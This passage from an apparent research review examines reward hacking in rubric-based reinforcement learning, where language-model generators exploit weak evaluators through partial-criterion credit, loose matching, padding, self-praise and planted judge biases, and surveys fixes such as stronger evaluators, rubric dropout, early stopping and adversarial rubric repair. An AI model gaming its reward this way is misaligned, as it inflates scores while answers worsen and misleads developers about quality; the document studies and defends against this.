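| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

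The paper calls the last two columns false-positive and false-negative rates, but each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so these columns show shares of all criteria. Calculating Youden's index (J) from them also requires knowing how many criteria the replies met. For GPT-4o-mini in medicine, J would be 0.63 if the replies met 30% of the criteria, but only 0.21 if they met 10%.

To follow hacking during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the evaluator had just started to credit:

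exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the evaluator passes it now but failed it 25 training steps earlier. Suppose the evaluator newly credits a reply for advising against ibuprofen (5 points) and for naming bleeding as the danger (3 points), and the whole panel rejects the second credit. The panel has then rejected 3 of the 8 newly credited points, so the exploitation rate is 37.5%.

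With the weak evaluator, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong evaluator, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The problem isn't limited to small models. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points when trained on the medical questions with the weak evaluator.

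The level of the exploitation rate is harder to interpret than its trend. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit makes the count conservative. But an evaluator that makes random errors will newly credit some unmet criteria at every check, even if the generator hasn't changed. The rate can also rise because real improvements have run out, even if the number of false credits hasn't increased.

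Quality also stalled on other measures. In the medical run with the weak evaluator, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the evaluator's reward kept rising. The HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. With the strong evaluator, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

The panel is not the truth either. When medical and science experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each field, the panel's members matched them with F1 scores of 79 to 81. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. By this measure the weak evaluator was only four to six points worse than the strong one. An audit on a fixed set of replies might have passed it as slightly inferior, yet its mistakes grew into a much larger problem during training. (Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once,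 so some of the difference could be chance.)

### Three families of mistake

GPT-5.4 described the fault behind each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into families. Applied to warfarin, they look like this:

| Family | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names bleeding and explains the effect on platelets | Names bleeding only |
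| Implied content | 34.6% | Explains why paracetamol is safer | Recommends paracetamol without a reason |
| Loose matching | 29.4% | States that ibuprofen impairs platelets | States that ibuprofen "affects the blood" |

Credit for implied content is the most worrying kind of false credit when training a model to explain its outputs, because it rewards the generator for explanations it hasn't given. In about a sixth of all false credits, the reply made the main claim but left out the required reason, contrast or qualification.

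The weak evaluator gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that the generator increasingly produced the kinds of replies that language-model judges generally misjudge, rather than learning a single trick.

### Planting a preference in the evaluator

A real judge has many quirks at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a generator has found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted one quirk at a time in a test environment called CHERRL. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each reply against a rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the reply contained a chosen feature. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed layout. Because the two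 scores were kept separate, the researchers could see when the bonus began to replace quality.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering HealthBench's medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs:

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
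| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor replies during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good replies. Within each task, hacking started sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces both. By that reasoning, an evaluator that over-rewards safety disclaimers is more dangerous than one that over-rewards limericks, because careful medical replies already contain disclaimers. However, there were only six runs, and the two lowest ratios and two latest starts all came from runs with self-praise, so something else about self-praise could be responsible.

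The two runs without hacking gave a bonus for blessing phrases in the instruction task and for the layout in the medical task. The researchers think the generator produced these features too rarely to learn from the bonus.

Once hacking started, its speed depended on how easily the generator could produce the feature. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the other features at least 95% of the time. The layout took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring replies, and changing the size of the bonus made almost no difference.

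Self-praise was the slowest planted preference to appear, but it did the most damage to the HealthBench score. Training without a planted preference raised the score from 42.8% to 47.4%. With a planted preference, the score after training was 44.4% for rewarded words, 43.2% for blessings and 36.1% for self-praise. Self-praise also did the most damage in the instruction task.

A detection agent that read only the training logs located the start of hacking to within 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases. The agent detects hacking but doesn't prevent it, and Wang and colleagues haven't tested it on several quirks at once.

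### When the standard leaves something out

In Scale AI's medical run with the strong evaluator, the panel compared the trained model's replies with the original model's. Judging by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. The same three models, judging without the rubrics, preferred the original on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

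| Quality | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Nearly all of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward including something. Training raised the share of these criteria that the replies met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the criteria for being correct or leaving something out fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Replies grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

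As replies met more of the criteria for what to include, they made more false claims because they were longer and made more claims overall. The proportion of false claims didn't rise. The patient on warfarin, for example, might get sound advice about ibuprofen in a page of risk factors, a couple of which are false.

The judges "without the rubrics" still had written instructions, and these favoured the original model. The judges had to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate reply. The scale for factual correctness was also based on the number of errors rather than their proportion, so a longer reply could score lower even if its sentences were just as reliable. The reversal is real, but its size depends on these choices, and no human judges compared the replies.

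*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same failure on a different test. After rubric training, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria, written by physicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

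Judges with no rubric were less consistent. In medicine, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 93.6% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 65.7%. In science, the figures were 90.3% and 1.2%. A developer who relied on just one of these judges could conclude that science training had made the model's outputs much worse or much better, depending on the judge.

### How adding up criteria rewards padding

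Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what the rubrics omit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it more to the weighted sum, which lets a reply make up for leaving out the crucial advice by mentioning several minor points.

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, to test whether it could be hacked. Adding a medical term without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size as the change from a harmless rewording. A reply could therefore drop its main advice, add one medical term and still receive a higher reward.

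They then trained the model with different ways of combining the criteria:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Question-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, replies 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each rubric as two to five groups of criteria. A reply earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The generator can still gain points by adding material that satisfies another group. Its replies averaged 9,800 characters after training, up from 3,000 before.

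Shortening the replies barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Changing how the criteria were combined, but not their wording, recovered between a third and two-fifths of it. That is good evidence that the weighted sum does harm, but even with the best version, the model still scored well below its starting point on the physicians' criteria.

Putting every criterion into a single all-or-nothing group did no better on those criteria, scoring 36.9, and it gave identical rewards to all the replies within about two-thirds of the groups sampled for GRPO. The theory of learning speed predicts this drawback of removing partial credit.

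The damage also varied by subject. On a smaller set of questions, the comparable score fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why the writing score rose.

### Reducing the evaluator's mistakes

Using GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger evaluator kept the exploitation rate from rising and reduced the effects of incomplete rubrics. When replies were judged without the rubrics, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. Replies also grew less in length, perhaps because vague mentions earned less credit. However, the panel unanimously judged at least 15% of the stronger evaluator's new credits to be false.

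Running the evaluator is expensive because it has to mark every reply. In the medical run, with 16 replies per question and five passes through the data, it had to mark about a million replies. Developers therefore often choose a cheap evaluator.

**Dropping criteria at random.** In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the cheap evaluator but removed a random part of each rubric at every training step. The evaluator scores all replies in a group on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. Shan and Shao describe rubric hacking as overfitting to one fixed rubric, which dropout is meant to prevent.

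Suppose one reply leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If training drops half of the criteria, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the first reply's lead is sometimes 4 and sometimes zero, while the second's usually stays near 2. The method therefore makes the reward noisier for a reply that depends on a single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and haven't shown that the added noise causes the benefit.

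They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the evaluator and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 20 times the price or more per token, mark the replies to separate test questions:

| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 | Criteria only GPT-4o-mini passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
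| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. With dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without it. The method needs no extra calls to the evaluator, but the best setting varied between models. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria left the score slightly below that of ordinary training. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the replies produced a score of 27.0%, also below that of the unchanged rubric.

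Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently, because a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion can keep rewarding the same trick. Each result comes from a single run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked against written criteria, so the experiment provides little evidence about qualities those criteria omit.

**Stopping early.** In both fields, the best score without dropout was higher than the average score late in training with dropout. Stopping at the best checkpoint would therefore have worked better than dropout, although that checkpoint is easier to identify afterwards than during training.

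Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this that doesn't need an outside judge. They show the generator the rubric, have it write ten replies to each of 300 questions, and then measure how probable those replies are with and without the rubric in view:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative. At −0.3, a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. A gap nearer zero means the generator has learned to write as if it had been given the rubric. This is hard to achieve, because the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the rubric, while the weak medical run never scored above 0.38 without it.

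The gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. In the medical runs with the weak evaluator, stopping when the gap peaked gave a panel reward at most 0.13 points below that of the best possible stopping point. Choosing when to stop by the evaluator's own reward gave a panel reward 0.45 to 1.81 points below it. The gap is an accurate signal, but stopping early could recover little reward in these runs.

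It also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because the replies it uses as a target follow that same rubric. With the strong evaluator, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even as judges without the rubrics preferred the original model. Stopping early may not be practical for this failure. In a repeat of the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

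### Repairing rubrics before training

A developer can instead look for omissions in a rubric before the generator exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to attack a rubric and another to repair it. The attacker writes a bad reply that meets every criterion. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the reply is seriously flawed, and the repairer then changes the rubric so that the reply loses marks. The process, called RubricArmor, runs for up to seven rounds.

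The earlier warfarin rubric covers advice against ibuprofen, the danger of bleeding, and false statements about how either drug works. A reply could satisfy all of it and still recommend twice the safe dose of paracetamol. If an attacker found this reply, the rubric would gain a criterion about the dose.

On nine sets of paired replies, repaired rubrics gave the better reply the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The repairs mostly improved existing criteria rather than adding new ones. Both the attack and the deliberate flaw contributed to accuracy, which fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing a reply.

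Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three generators and compared the results for each on five measures. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-corrected win rate on a general test was 15.6% before training, 18.2% with unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% with repaired ones. Repair had a much smaller benefit for the stronger Qwen3-4B, whose win rate was 41.7% with unrepaired rubrics and 42.4% with repaired ones.

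The paper fairly calls these results "indirect evidence" about reward hacking, since they show better models at the end of training but not whether reward and quality diverged during it. The method requires several rounds of model calls for each rubric, done once before training. It can find only flaws that the attacker can invent and the judge can recognise.

In RubricArmor, each criterion should test one thing, and all criteria count equally toward the total. Splitting compound criteria should reduce false credit for answers that meet only part of one. But the medical experiments with ProRubric suggest that many small, separately rewarded criteria encourage padding. Putting the repaired criteria into all-or-nothing groups might avoid both problems and would be worth testing.

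### Comparison with learned reward models

Written criteria separate the qualities being judged, but in most of the experiments above, the training algorithm added the scores for each criterion into a single score, and the generator exploited the sum. Many researchers expect explicit standards to be harder to hack than a learned reward model, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that written criteria narrow the loopholes. The survey also argues that hacking often arises because a single score compresses too much, and adding the criteria together produces such a score.

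*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) makes a theoretical case for rubrics. It cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria will miss some possible true reward, and treats this as a weakness of single scores. But a fixed rubric is a finite set of criteria, so the proof applies to rubrics at least as directly.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a better argument. It uses the standard formula in which training multiplies a reply's probability by exp(reward ÷ β). If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best reply gets about 22,000 times the boost of the worst, so mistakes about which replies are best matter far more than mistakes about poor ones. To learn which replies are best, an evaluator needs examples of excellent ones, which usually have to come from a stronger model. A learned reward model may learn to reward that model's style,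 whereas a rubric doesn't score style unless a criterion mentions it.

In the medical experiment, the model trained with the initial rubrics beat a fixed opponent 21.7% of the time. This rose to 34.4% when a language model refined the rubrics by comparing excellent replies. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the contests, so any blind spots it had in both roles might not show up in these win rates. The score on HealthBench, which uses experts' criteria, also rose, from 30.0% to 35.1%. These main results compare the initial rubrics with the refined ones, but they don't include a comparison with a learned reward model.

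In a direct comparison on biographies, Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding a model by checking every claim left fewer than half as many wrong facts as using a learned reward model. However, the same checker graded the test results, and a biography's facts are easier to check than the quality of medical advice. For open-ended answers, Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that quality rises, peaks and then declines when rubrics provide the reward, as Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models in 2023.

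A fair test would build a rubric and a learned reward model from the same examples, train the same generator against each, continue training well past the peak, and ask people to judge the replies. Without such a test, the stronger argument for explicit standards is still that people can inspect them, as Mahmoud and colleagues did when they traced false credits to particular criteria.
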